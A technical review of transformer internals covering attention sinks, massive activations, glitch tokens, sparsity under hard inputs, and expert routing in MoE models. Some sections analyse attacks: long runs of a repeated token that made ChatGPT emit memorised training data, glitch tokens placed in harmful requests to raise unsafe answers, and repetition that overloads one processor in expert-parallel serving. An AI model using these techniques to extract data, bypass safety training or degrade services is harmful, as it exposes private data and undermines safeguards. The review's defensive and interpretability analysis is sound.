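Barbero and colleagues argue that models need such a switch to limit over-mixing, the excessive averaging that leads to over-smoothing and representational collapse. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B's hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. However, a prompt without BOS may itself be unlike the model's training data, which could also have affected the result.

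Their training experiments show how large that problem can be. In a small model trained with BOS always in first position, 91% of heads had a sink. When the researchers removed BOS, almost none did, and prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed BOS formed its sink on whatever token came first, and its loss barely depended on BOS. So a sink can form without a special token, but a model trained with one always in first position can come to depend on it.

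If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Both predictions held. Models with 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but many more when trained on longer sequences. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave BOS at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The Llama figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a model with more heads may have more specialised ones that are idle on most text.

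### How the first token becomes a sink

Yona and colleagues traced how the attention sink forms in LLaMA-2-7B. The process begins in the first attention layer, where a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the token attends mainly to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is just its own value vector. A single neuron in the first feed-forward network is enough to separate such outputs from those of later tokens. The first token's output differs because it has no other token to attend to, and its position number plays no direct part.

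In the next layer, two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to a few entries of the hidden state. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how the numbers get so large. In many current models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the hidden state, so doubling the input in the direction that triggers the neuron can quadruple its output. The enlarged entries, called massive activations, are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026).

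Massive activations attract attention because the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the next attention layer. For example, two tokens might have the hidden states (1000, 1, −2, 1) and (1000, −3, 2, 0). Dividing each by its root mean square, which is about 500, gives (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0). These are almost identical, so sink tokens get nearly the same key in every prompt, and many heads have learned queries that match it.

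The timing of massive activations fits this account. *Transient Reserves* reports that they appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the norm (length) of the first token's hidden state jumps in the layer where LLaMA-2-7B's sink appears. Timing alone can't establish a cause, so interventions are more informative.

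In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) took ordinary text without a BOS token and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The table shows the share of all heads in which that token then received, on average, more than 30% of the attention.

| Model | Normal attention | Token 16 attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74% |
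| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15% |

Forcing a token to attend only to itself in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of this effect, while doing so in middle or late layers produced almost none. In a separate test, giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position didn't substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models. A token that can attend only to itself in the early layers can therefore become a sink anywhere in the text, though something else must limit the effect in Mistral.

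GPT-2 forms its attention sink differently. It adds a position vector to each token, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that the sink depends partly on how the first feed-forward network transforms that vector. The sink also depends on a learned bias in the queries and on the structure of the keys, and disrupting any of the three weakens, removes or moves it. Each copy of a repeated token in GPT-2 has a different position vector, so a long run of copies shouldn't imitate a first token as easily.

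### How a long run earns the same mark

The convergence theorem implies that the first attention layer gives a late copy of a repeated token nearly the same output as a first token, so the copy should get the same mark. Yona and colleagues tested the effect on the sink neurons by measuring the hidden state's norm in the layer where the sink forms. For three words, the norm grew with the number of repeats until it was close to the BOS token's, far above the average for ordinary text. In LLaMA-2's later layers, a repeated "the" also received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

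They then tested whether the sink neurons cause the large norms. They repeated each of six words 1,200 times and ran LLaMA-2 on them, first normally and then with the sink neurons' activity set to zero. Zeroing the neurons sharply reduced the large norms for both the BOS token and the repeated words. Ablations in LLaMA-1, Llama-3 and Mistral gave similar results. This is strong evidence that first tokens and long runs use the same neurons, but it concerns only the size of hidden states and doesn't show how the neurons affect the model's output.

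The number of repeats needed to create a sink varied about ninefold between models:

| Model | Repeats needed | Layer of sink neurons (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 |

Much shorter runs are enough when nothing comes before them. Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of 64 identical tokens without BOS, and massive activations appeared at every position. When they put a different token in third place, massive activations appeared at the two tokens before it and subsided after it. With only identical tokens, attention averages copies of one value vector, so even the second token gets the same attention output as the first. When a different token comes before the run, the run has to be long enough to dilute that token's contribution to the average, which probably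 explains the thresholds in the hundreds and thousands.

The same pattern was weaker in Mistral-7B and weakest in Pythia-1B, where it depended on the tokens used. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found it in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. The sink token's hidden state and value vector had unusually low variance across their entries in natural text. In repeated text, these variances became nearly the same at every position, so every position resembled a sink.

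Massive activations occur here without an attention sink at the first token. In Kiya and colleagues' uniform sequences, no head in any of the five models gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. If a thousand tokens attract attention equally, each gets about 0.1%. A long run thus spreads the attention a single sink would normally receive across many tokens.

### From false sinks to unrelated text

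A long run of repeated tokens may cause the failure by making the model behave as if a new document had begun. Developers often join many documents into one training sequence, with a special marker between them. The model learns to ignore what came before the marker because it is usually irrelevant to what follows. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has a similar effect. In LLaMA-7B, they compared the final attention layer's query for each token with its query for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The queries quickly became similar for repeated tokens but not for ordinary text.

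A reset of this kind would explain why the model abandons its instructions and writes something that resembles a web page, but not why the page is a memorised one. LLaMA-7B also stopped repeating but didn't produce training data in these tests. Nasr and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT was more vulnerable because OpenAI had trained it many times on the same text, which increases memorisation.

Yona and colleagues also state that it is unknown how a false sink leads to leaked text. Their main example of leakage comes from Pythia-12B, whose training data are public. After 50 repeats of a word, the model wrote a paragraph on 3D printing that paraphrased a web page in that data. A paraphrase is much weaker evidence of memorisation here than a match of 50 consecutive tokens, since many pages describe 3D printing in similar terms.

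They also report that some words never created sinks in LLaMA-2, including three of the six in the ablation test. The theorem predicts that every token's state will eventually converge, so the runs may have been too short. Alternatively, these tokens may produce only weak sinks even when they come first. Only LLaMA-2 showed the first-layer behaviour, although the large norms and sink neurons also appeared in the other three models. Kiya and colleagues' intervention is therefore better evidence that a similar mark exists in other models.

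### Similar tokens and a patch

A run can contain different tokens. Yona and colleagues found that different attention heads in LLaMA-2's first layer produce the mark for different groups of tokens, so two different tokens from the same group can both receive it. In two example pairs without BOS, both tokens had norms between 14 and 19 after the second layer, far above any ordinary token's. A filter that looks only for exact repetition would miss these inputs. The researchers didn't measure how often these inputs make a model produce unrelated or memorised text, and most chat software adds a BOS token, so the practical risk is unclear.

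The patch takes the sink neuron's activity at the prompt's second token, where it is normally low, and copies that value to every later position, including those of tokens the model writes. The first token keeps its sink, and no other token can acquire one through that neuron. The researchers support the patch with two examples in LLaMA-1 and give no success rate.

They tested for side effects on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

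| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the two LLaMA models, but Mistral's score fell on all five tests, by an average of 0.68 percentage points, which suggests a small but real loss in performance. LLaMA-1's MMLU score was only about 30% to begin with, and guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly detect any damage. The table also leaves out Llama-3, the newest model in the study.

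The patch depends on the second token being ordinary. If a prompt had no BOS and began with two identical tokens, the second could already carry the mark, and the patch would copy its high value everywhere. The patch changes only one early neuron, so it doesn't directly prevent sinks from forming later in the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which examines 11 model families, finds that feed-forward networks in middle layers turn more tokens into weaker sinks. The patch also doesn't stop the hidden states of repeated tokens from converging, because it only blocks the amplification.

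### Experts that create sinks

In an MoE model, the neurons that enlarge the first token's state belong to particular experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found three such "super experts" among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of three successive early layers. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert's output exceeded 64. The researchers found ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1 and one among Mixtral's 256 experts. In the models they compared, the super experts were the same before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and largely the same for text, mathematics and code.

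The router gives these super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token, but spreads its scores more evenly for other tokens. Each super expert adds to the massive activation in turn, whereas in a dense model the activation typically forms within a single layer.

Su and colleagues tested how much depends on the super experts by making the model skip them whenever the router chose them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first token lost about 90% or more of its attention across layers. The average score on nine tasks fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.6 to 42.4. Skipping three random experts made almost no difference. When the model skipped the super experts in the mode where it reasons at length before answering, its score on harder mathematics problems fell from 88 to 1.4. In nearly every one of these answers, it repeated the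 same text until it reached the length limit.

Repetition can disturb the attention sink, and losing the sink can make a model repeat itself. The second result may be confounded, because losing super experts may also remove other useful functions. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats super experts as the main source of sinks in MoE models.

If a repeated token's hidden state becomes similar to a first token's, the router should start sending the repeated token to the super experts too. Su and colleagues didn't test long repetition, and Kiya and colleagues say their results may not extend to MoE models. Counting which experts run on repeated tokens would test the prediction.

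### Models without sinks

Newer designs let attention heads add almost nothing to the model's activations without a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the model multiplies the output of attention by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. A gate near 0 removes most of the output. The study compared over 30 variants of dense and MoE models, and the first models free of attention sinks were released with it.

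*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites figures from that work for a 15-billion-parameter model. Gating cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate value, activations still shrank, but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention. This is further evidence that massive activations and sinks can change separately.

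Another design adds a learned constant $b$ to the softmax, as if there were one more token with a fixed score and an empty value. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary attention weights by a gate. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, $\alpha_t$ its ordinary weight and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, the new weight is

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \alpha_t \cdot \sigma\!\left(\ln \sum_j e^{s_j} - b\right)$$

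With $b = 3$, the head stays mostly off until it has a good match. Ten irrelevant tokens that all score 0 get weights that add up to only 0.33. If one of the ten scores 8 instead, the weights add up to 0.99.

The two designs should respond differently to a long run of repeated tokens. In the first layer, a gate computed from the current token is the same for every copy, so late copies still approach the state of a lone token, but the massive activation that follows should disappear. With the learned constant, a lone token with a score of 0 receives a weight of only 0.05, while a thousand copies together receive 0.98. Late copies would still become alike, but they would no longer resemble a first token. These predictions follow from the formulas and need testing in trained models.

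Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, departs further from standard attention. In 69 of its 93 layers it replaces softmax attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates token by token, and it uses gated attention in the other 24. Its developers published benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but, as Rizwan and colleagues point out, no measurements of sinks. Rizwan's group tested four models of about a million parameters each, and gating did not reduce the sink at that size. These results leave open whether a large model of this kind still fails on long runs of a repeated token.

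## What unfamiliar and difficult inputs do to activations

An input that repeats nothing can still be unusual if it poses a hard problem, contradicts what the model learned in training, or contains tokens that the model has hardly ever seen. The last hidden state tends to be more concentrated in a few coordinates when prompts are harder or stranger. This tendency appears in averages over many prompts but is too weak to identify a single hard question. The evidence about rare tokens is stronger because researchers can replace a rare token with others that spell the same text.

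### Measuring how concentrated a hidden state is

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the hidden state of a prompt's last token in the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. Their main measure is the share of the vector's squared length that its largest coordinates hold. If $T$ is the set of the 10% of coordinates with the largest absolute values, the share is

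$$E_{10\%}(h) = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} h_j^2}{\sum_{j} h_j^2}$$

The two vectors below both have length 5. With ten coordinates, the top 10% is a single one.

| Vector | Top-10% share | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 9/25 = 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16/25 = 0.64 | 0.9 |

Jin and colleagues call a vector like the lower one sparser. Real hidden states rarely contain exact zeros, so "sparse" here means that a few coordinates dominate. This is unrelated to sparsity in MoE models, which skip whole experts.

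The researchers also report the mean absolute value, which falls when a vector of fixed length becomes sparser, but also when the whole vector shrinks. Halving every number in the upper row cuts the mean to 0.65 and leaves the top-10% share at 0.36, so the share is the safer measure of sparsity. For comparison, a long vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve has a top-10% share of about 0.44.

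### Four ways to make a prompt harder

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, Qwen2.5-7B had sparser hidden states at the harder levels. Across the levels, its accuracy had a correlation of −0.915 with the top-10% share and 0.897 with the mean absolute value. Both correlations only narrowly pass the usual 5% significance test, which with five data points requires a correlation stronger than about 0.88.

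Jin and colleagues next added five or ten wrong options to multiple-choice questions that already had ten, for instance by flipping the sign of an existing option. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B became sparser with each addition in nearly every subject, and four other models showed the same trend on average.

In another test, the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. One false passage said that an equation shows that nine expressions are equal, and the question asked how many expressions an equation shows to be equal. Models with up to about 70 billion parameters had sparser hidden states after false passages than after true ones.

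The last test kept the question fixed and lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the middle layers barely changed, while the final layers became sparser as the text grew.

For single problems the effect is much weaker. The researchers measured it on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings:

| Model and layer | Correlation of difficulty with top-10% share |
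|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 |

Squaring the correlations shows that difficulty accounts for about 7% of the variation in the smaller model's last layer and 2% in the larger one's. This is compatible with the high correlations on MATH-500, because averaging over many problems removes most of the differences between individual problems and can make a weak effect look almost perfectly regular.

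The direction is reversed in layer 8. Jin and colleagues think the effect emerges late because the final layers gather the evidence for an answer. A simpler explanation may be that the last hidden state has to specify the next token, so its sparsity depends on which answers the model predicts and with what probability, regardless of how the model processed the question.

### Whether difficulty and unfamiliarity come apart

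The study's title refers to distribution shift, but the abstract of the November 2026 version is mainly about difficulty. An input can be unfamiliar without being hard, such as an easy question in a rare dialect. The mathematics tests vary difficulty but don't establish whether the harder problems are also less like the training data. Extra options and longer backgrounds make a prompt harder, but they also change its length and layout.

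A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B better separates the two. The model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a mango's flesh, after different kinds of context. The table gives an example of each kind and the average over all prompts of that kind.

| Context before the question | Top-10% share |
|---|---|
| "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.672 |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.677 |
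| "On the inside, bananas are green." | 0.694 |
| "Promotion" | 0.820 |

Compared with the true statement about bananas, the false one raised the share by 0.022 and the stray word raised it by 0.149, nearly seven times as much. A stray word hardly makes the question harder, so this is the best evidence in the study that an odd prompt has an effect of its own. But the one-word context also makes the prompt shorter, which may explain some of the difference. A test with no context is needed to show how much length matters.

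### A model trained on invented facts

To control what was familiar, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Q12 P5 Q40", and the model learns to predict the second entity. Some facts follow from others by rules, in the way that a mother's brother is an uncle. The researchers then tested the models on facts from the training data and on unseen facts that the rules imply. The largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, gave these results after 2,500 training steps:

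| Test facts | Accuracy | Top-10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 45.67% |
| Unseen, implied by a rule of three or more steps | 63% | 45.86% |
| Unseen, implied by a rule of one or two steps | 38% | 46.22% |

The results fall in the predicted order but span only about half a percentage point. In the three smaller models, hidden states were no sparser for unseen facts with long rules than for facts seen in training.

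Surprisingly, the short rules are harder. Jin and colleagues explain that a short rule is easy to satisfy, so the same question often has several valid answers. This ambiguity lowers accuracy, however familiar the rule is. The gap between seen and unseen facts therefore reflects familiarity, while the gap between long and short rules mostly reflects ambiguity. The paper's main text calls the long-rule facts in-distribution, but its appendix calls them out-of-distribution.

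The researchers also followed the largest model through 5,000 steps of training, using a fixed set of training facts. The share held by the top 5% of coordinates rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 near step 1,300, while accuracy climbed from around 10% to over 60%. The share then fell to 0.278, with accuracy at about 75%. On their account, the model first picks out a few coordinates that carry the main structure, then spreads the information over many as it gets more practice. They reason that the model has not had that practice with unfamiliar inputs, so the hidden states for those inputs stay concentrated.

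This is plausible, but density alone is a poor sign of familiarity, because an untrained network has dense hidden states for every input even though it has seen none of them. For random numbers from a normal distribution, the top-5% share is about 0.28, so by this measure the hidden states are no more concentrated than noise at either the start or the end of training.

A mathematical argument accompanies the experiment. It describes how the hidden state $h_i$ of training example $i$ changes over time:

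$$\dot{h}_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} K_{ik}\, g_k - \lambda h_i + r_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $g_k$ is the gradient of the error on example $k$, $K_{ik}$ measures how strongly learning from example $k$ moves $h_i$, and $r_i$ is a small remainder. The term $\lambda h_i$ comes from weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero. Early in training, weight decay can outweigh the other terms and lower the mean absolute value. Later, if the model still gets some examples wrong and certain other conditions hold, the gradients from those examples raise it again.

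The argument doesn't explain the experiment well. The researchers trained the toy models without weight decay. Decay also shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, which lowers the mean absolute value but leaves the top-10% share unchanged. The later growth comes from examples the model still gets wrong, whereas the account to be explained concerns inputs it has mastered.

None of this shows that sparse hidden states cause wrong answers. A hard problem could separately make the state sparser and the answer worse. A causal test would make the hidden state denser or sparser while keeping the prompt fixed, and check whether the answers change. Jin and colleagues used the measure to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching their sparsity to that of the question. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of MATH-500, against 75.2% with an existing method of choosing examples. This gain of seven problems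 out of 500 would require only a correlation between sparsity and difficulty. The researchers studied dense models and did not establish whether routing in an MoE model would absorb the shift.

### Tokens that training almost missed

Rare tokens affect a model at its first step, when it looks up a vector for each token. Developers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data gets its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's training data. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT models behaved strangely when asked to repeat it. Such tokens became known as glitch tokens.

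Land and Bartolo (2024) explained in *Fishing for Magikarp* why the input vectors of untrained tokens end up close to zero and to one another. In most models, training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the vector keeps its initial values, which are usually small, or weight decay shrinks it towards zero. If weight decay removes 0.01% of the vector's length at each step, about 0.005% remains after 100,000 steps. Because the vectors are so similar, they give the model little information to tell untrained tokens apart.

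Some models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. Each training step makes incorrect tokens less likely, so the vectors of tokens that are never correct drift in a common direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and ranked the other tokens by the angle between their vectors and this average.

The researchers then tested the 2% of each vocabulary ranked most suspicious, using prompts that would make a normal token very likely. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of the vocabulary failed. In OLMo, an open model with public training data, the suspicion ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in training. A test of 49,575 OLMo tokens found 191 failures, 175 of them in the top 2%, so testing only that group would have missed 16.

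A mismatch between tokeniser and training data greatly increased the number of bad tokens. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokeniser with different training data, had 200 confirmed bad tokens, while the two GPT-2 models had 49 and 67. Pythia 6.7B, whose tokeniser and training data came from the same text collection, had only 14. A single document can be enough to create a bad token. Several in the coding model StarCoder2 came from one list of Wordle solutions.

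Glitch tokens also disturb activations after the embedding lookup. *GlitchProber* (2024) ran Llama 2 on 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens and the same number containing normal tokens. Some attention heads distributed their weights quite differently between the two sets, and the feed-forward values for glitch tokens deviated from the tight cluster formed by normal tokens.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) ran a much broader test on ten models. It asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. Depending on the model, 11.9–19.5% of tokens were glitches by this definition. The models failed to repeat about 7–10% of tokens.

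These numbers don't show that under-training has become more common since 2024. Tang and colleagues required an exact match, so a model that dropped a leading space would fail. They also included tokens that are fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo excluded. A model's ability also affects the count. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on 15,878, although the two share a vocabulary.

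GlitchPatch replaces a glitch token with other tokens that decode to the same text. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game about building forts. After the replacement, it gave a relevant answer. The substitution fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average, and 82% of those that had failed the repetition task. The repetition figure matters because shorter tokens might make spelling and counting easier for reasons unrelated to the glitch.

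The improvement comes without any change to the text, so the failure must depend on which tokens represent the text. Undoing only the last merge that formed each token, which splits it in two, fixed 38–44% of the tokens in three models. To fix more, the researchers searched for the replacement that worked best for each token, then measured success with new prompts.

Glitch tokens also affect ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and put them into questions about named things, passages to copy and code to complete. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. When they inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. The cause of these changes in behaviour is well supported, but it is a defect in particular token vectors, so unfamiliar text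 in general may not have the same effect.

### Nonsense made of ordinary tokens

*Layer by Layer* (2025) tested Pythia-410M on strings of random tokens, which are meaningless even though the model knows each token. The random tokens made the hidden states within a prompt more varied, mainly in the first few layers. Jin and colleagues found their effect toward the end of the network, but the results don't conflict because the two papers measured different things. *Layer by Layer* measured how much the hidden states of different tokens vary, while Jin and colleagues measured how concentrated a single hidden state is.

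A trained model's normal processing in stages also depends partly on word order. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compares coherent and shuffled text by their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. In trained models, this number differed widely across layers for coherent text but only slightly for shuffled text.

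A model's predictions keep most of their structure when the prompt is nonsense. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far next-token probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. With empty prompts, random characters or nonsense syllables, transformers kept 88–93% of the distance they showed with meaningful prompts. Most of that structure therefore comes from the weights.

Nonsense input sometimes sends a model into a loop. In one case from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a Nemotron model correctly described its input as random-looking characters, then wrote an Arabic character that was absent from the input and repeated it until it reached the length limit. Qwen3-14B interpreted another odd string first as a foreign language and then as computer code. It wrote almost 15,000 tokens, nearly all of them the marker that opens a tool call,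 before offering to help. These extreme cases were chosen to illustrate rare behaviour, so they don't show how often nonsense has this effect. As with other loops, the original string may explain only how the repetition started.

### Whether such measures can flag an unusual input

A developer can build a reliable warning for under-trained tokens by ranking the vocabulary once, testing the suspicious tokens and keeping a list. Land and Bartolo found no false positives in OLMo among the tokens with the lowest scores, although the scores were noisier elsewhere. Such a list can't catch nonsense made of ordinary tokens.

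Measures of the hidden state could in principle detect difficulty, but they do poorly on single prompts. If difficulty and sparsity followed a joint normal distribution with the correlations from DeepMath-103K, the harder of two random problems would have the sparser hidden state 59% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 54% in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 50% by chance.

A threshold set for one model would also be of little use for another. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even a prompt with a normal context had a top-10% share of 0.67, far above the 0.46 that the toy model reached on its hardest facts. With other measures, even the direction of the effect can differ between models. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares intrinsic dimension with the uncertainty of predictions read from each layer, using 2,244 prompts. The correlation was positive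 in GPT-2 models but negative in most layers of Llama.

Very strange prompts may be easier to detect, since the average rose from 0.67 to 0.82 after a stray word. But to judge whether a detector is usable, we would also need to know how much the values for individual strange and ordinary prompts overlap, and how often the detector flags harmless text such as a table, a poem or a fragment of code.

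## How repetition concentrates expert routing

When a prompt repeats one token many times, an MoE model can send nearly all the copies to the same few experts, which can delay the answer. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang et al., December 2025, revised for ICML 2026) studies this effect in 14 models. It measures routes and delays but not the quality of the answers, so its results don't show whether the models behave differently.

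### Why copies of a token share a route

A router scores each expert by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed row of weights for that expert, so similar hidden states get similar scores. If two hidden states differ by a vector $d$, their scores for an expert differ by at most the length of $d$ times the length of that expert's row.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, published in April 2026, tightens this bound by separating the main directions in which hidden states vary from the minor ones. With $W_r$ as the router matrix and $\Pi$ as the operation that keeps only the main directions,

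$$\|W_r h_i - W_r h_j\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|W_r(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

The last term is small if the two states differ mostly in the main directions. The researchers checked the relation on pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states sometimes did too. The plots therefore support only the "sufficient" part of the abstract's claim that similar hidden states are "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use.

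Similar scores can still lead to different experts when the margin is small, most often among the lowest-ranked experts selected. In another test, the researchers removed the minor directions from the tenth-layer hidden states of several models, leaving 1,200 of 2,048 directions. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

For a whole prompt, what matters is the variance of the $n$ hidden states around their mean $\bar h$:

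$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|h_t - \bar{h}\|^2$$

If the variance of the token states is small enough, most tokens must go to the same experts. Suppose the mean state has a router margin of $m$ and each expert's row of weights has length at most $w$. A token closer to the mean than $m/2w$ must get the same experts as the mean, because each of its scores differs from the mean's by less than $m/2$. If the variance is $V$, at most a share $V/r^2$ of the tokens are at least $r$ from the mean, so at most a share $4w^2V/m^2$ can go to different experts. With $w = 1$, $m = 0.5$ and $V = 0.01$, at least 84% of the tokens go to the same experts. For the same $w$ and $m$, the formula guarantees nothing when the variance is 0.07 or more.

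The copies don't have to reach the limit described by the convergence theorem for this to happen. They all start from the same vector, and each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so they share a large component from the start.

### Concentration in short and long prompts

Huang and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with prompts of 100 to 16,384 tokens to see whether the effect depends on length. They also used five system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message. They measured the normalised entropy of expert use, averaged over the layers, which is low when a few experts receive most of the load.

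The published formula uses the share of tokens that reach each expert rather than the expert's share of all assignments, so the shares add up to $k$ instead of 1. For a perfectly even load over 128 experts with $k = 8$, the formula would give 4.57 instead of 1. The plotted curves presumably use rescaled shares.

Routing entropy stayed low and almost constant across all lengths and system prompts. A run of about a hundred repeated tokens is enough to concentrate routing. Attention sinks are therefore an unlikely cause, since creating one took between 450 and 4,000 repeats in the dense models that Yona's group tested.

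### Attractor experts

Huang and colleagues also looked for experts that receive many different repeated tokens. For each expert, they counted the vocabulary tokens that, when repeated, route more than 90% of the prompt to that expert. They published the counts for Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Kimi-Linear.

In the early and late layers, each expert received a fairly similar number of runs, and runs of different tokens might go to different sets of experts. In the middle layers, a few experts received most of the runs. The pattern was strongest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the runs were spread about evenly across all experts in the first three layers and the last one. In the layers between, the great majority of runs went to roughly eight experts, the number the model picks for each token.

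The similarity of copies explains why the tokens in a run of "cat" are routed to the same experts, but not why a run of "dog" is routed to those experts too. By the middle layers, runs of different tokens must share something that the router detects. Huang and colleagues suggest that training produces a fallback in which a few experts handle anomalous, meaningless text.

These experts may be a fallback for unfamiliar text in general, or they may respond to repetition itself. The evidence doesn't yet show which. A general fallback should also attract nonsense that contains no repetition. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports that the highest routing probability was lower for shuffled and reversed web texts than for the originals. That was the only routing measure in the test, and the paper does not report whether such texts go to these experts.

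The router is also predicted to send long runs to the super experts, which in Qwen3-30B-A3B are in three successive early layers. In the counts, no expert stood out in the first three layers, which is evidence against the prediction for any of those layers that contain super experts. However, the runs may have been too short to resemble a first token.

### Expert parallelism and its worst case

A large MoE model often doesn't fit on one processor. With expert parallelism, each processor stores some of every layer's experts. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The router picks the experts for each token, and the system sends the token's hidden state to the processors that store them. Each processor runs its experts on the hidden states it receives and returns the results. The next layer can't start until all the results are back, so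 one overloaded processor leaves the others idle.

Huang and colleagues calculate how bad this can get. With $D$ processors, each holds $N/D$ experts, and an even load gives it $k/D$ expert assignments per token. In the worst case, every token picks as many experts as possible on the same processor, which is $k$ or $N/D$, whichever is smaller. The busiest processor's load relative to an even share is then

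$$M = D \cdot \frac{\min(k,\, N/D)}{k}$$

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts and picks two for each token. On eight processors, each holds one expert, so the limit is $8 \times 1/2 = 4$, reached when two processors do all the work and the other six are idle. For a model with 256 experts and $k = 8$ on 32 processors, each processor holds eight experts, so the limit is $32 \times 8/8 = 32$, reached when one processor does all the work.

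Mixtral reaches its limit more easily than the larger model does. On eight processors, it reaches its limit of 4 whenever all tokens go to the same two experts, whichever two they are. The larger model reaches its limit of 32 only if all eight chosen experts are on one processor. If the eight were chosen at random, the odds against this would be about 13 trillion to one. In 43% of cases they would all be on different processors, for a ratio of 4, and in most other cases the busiest processor would hold two of them, for a ratio of 8.

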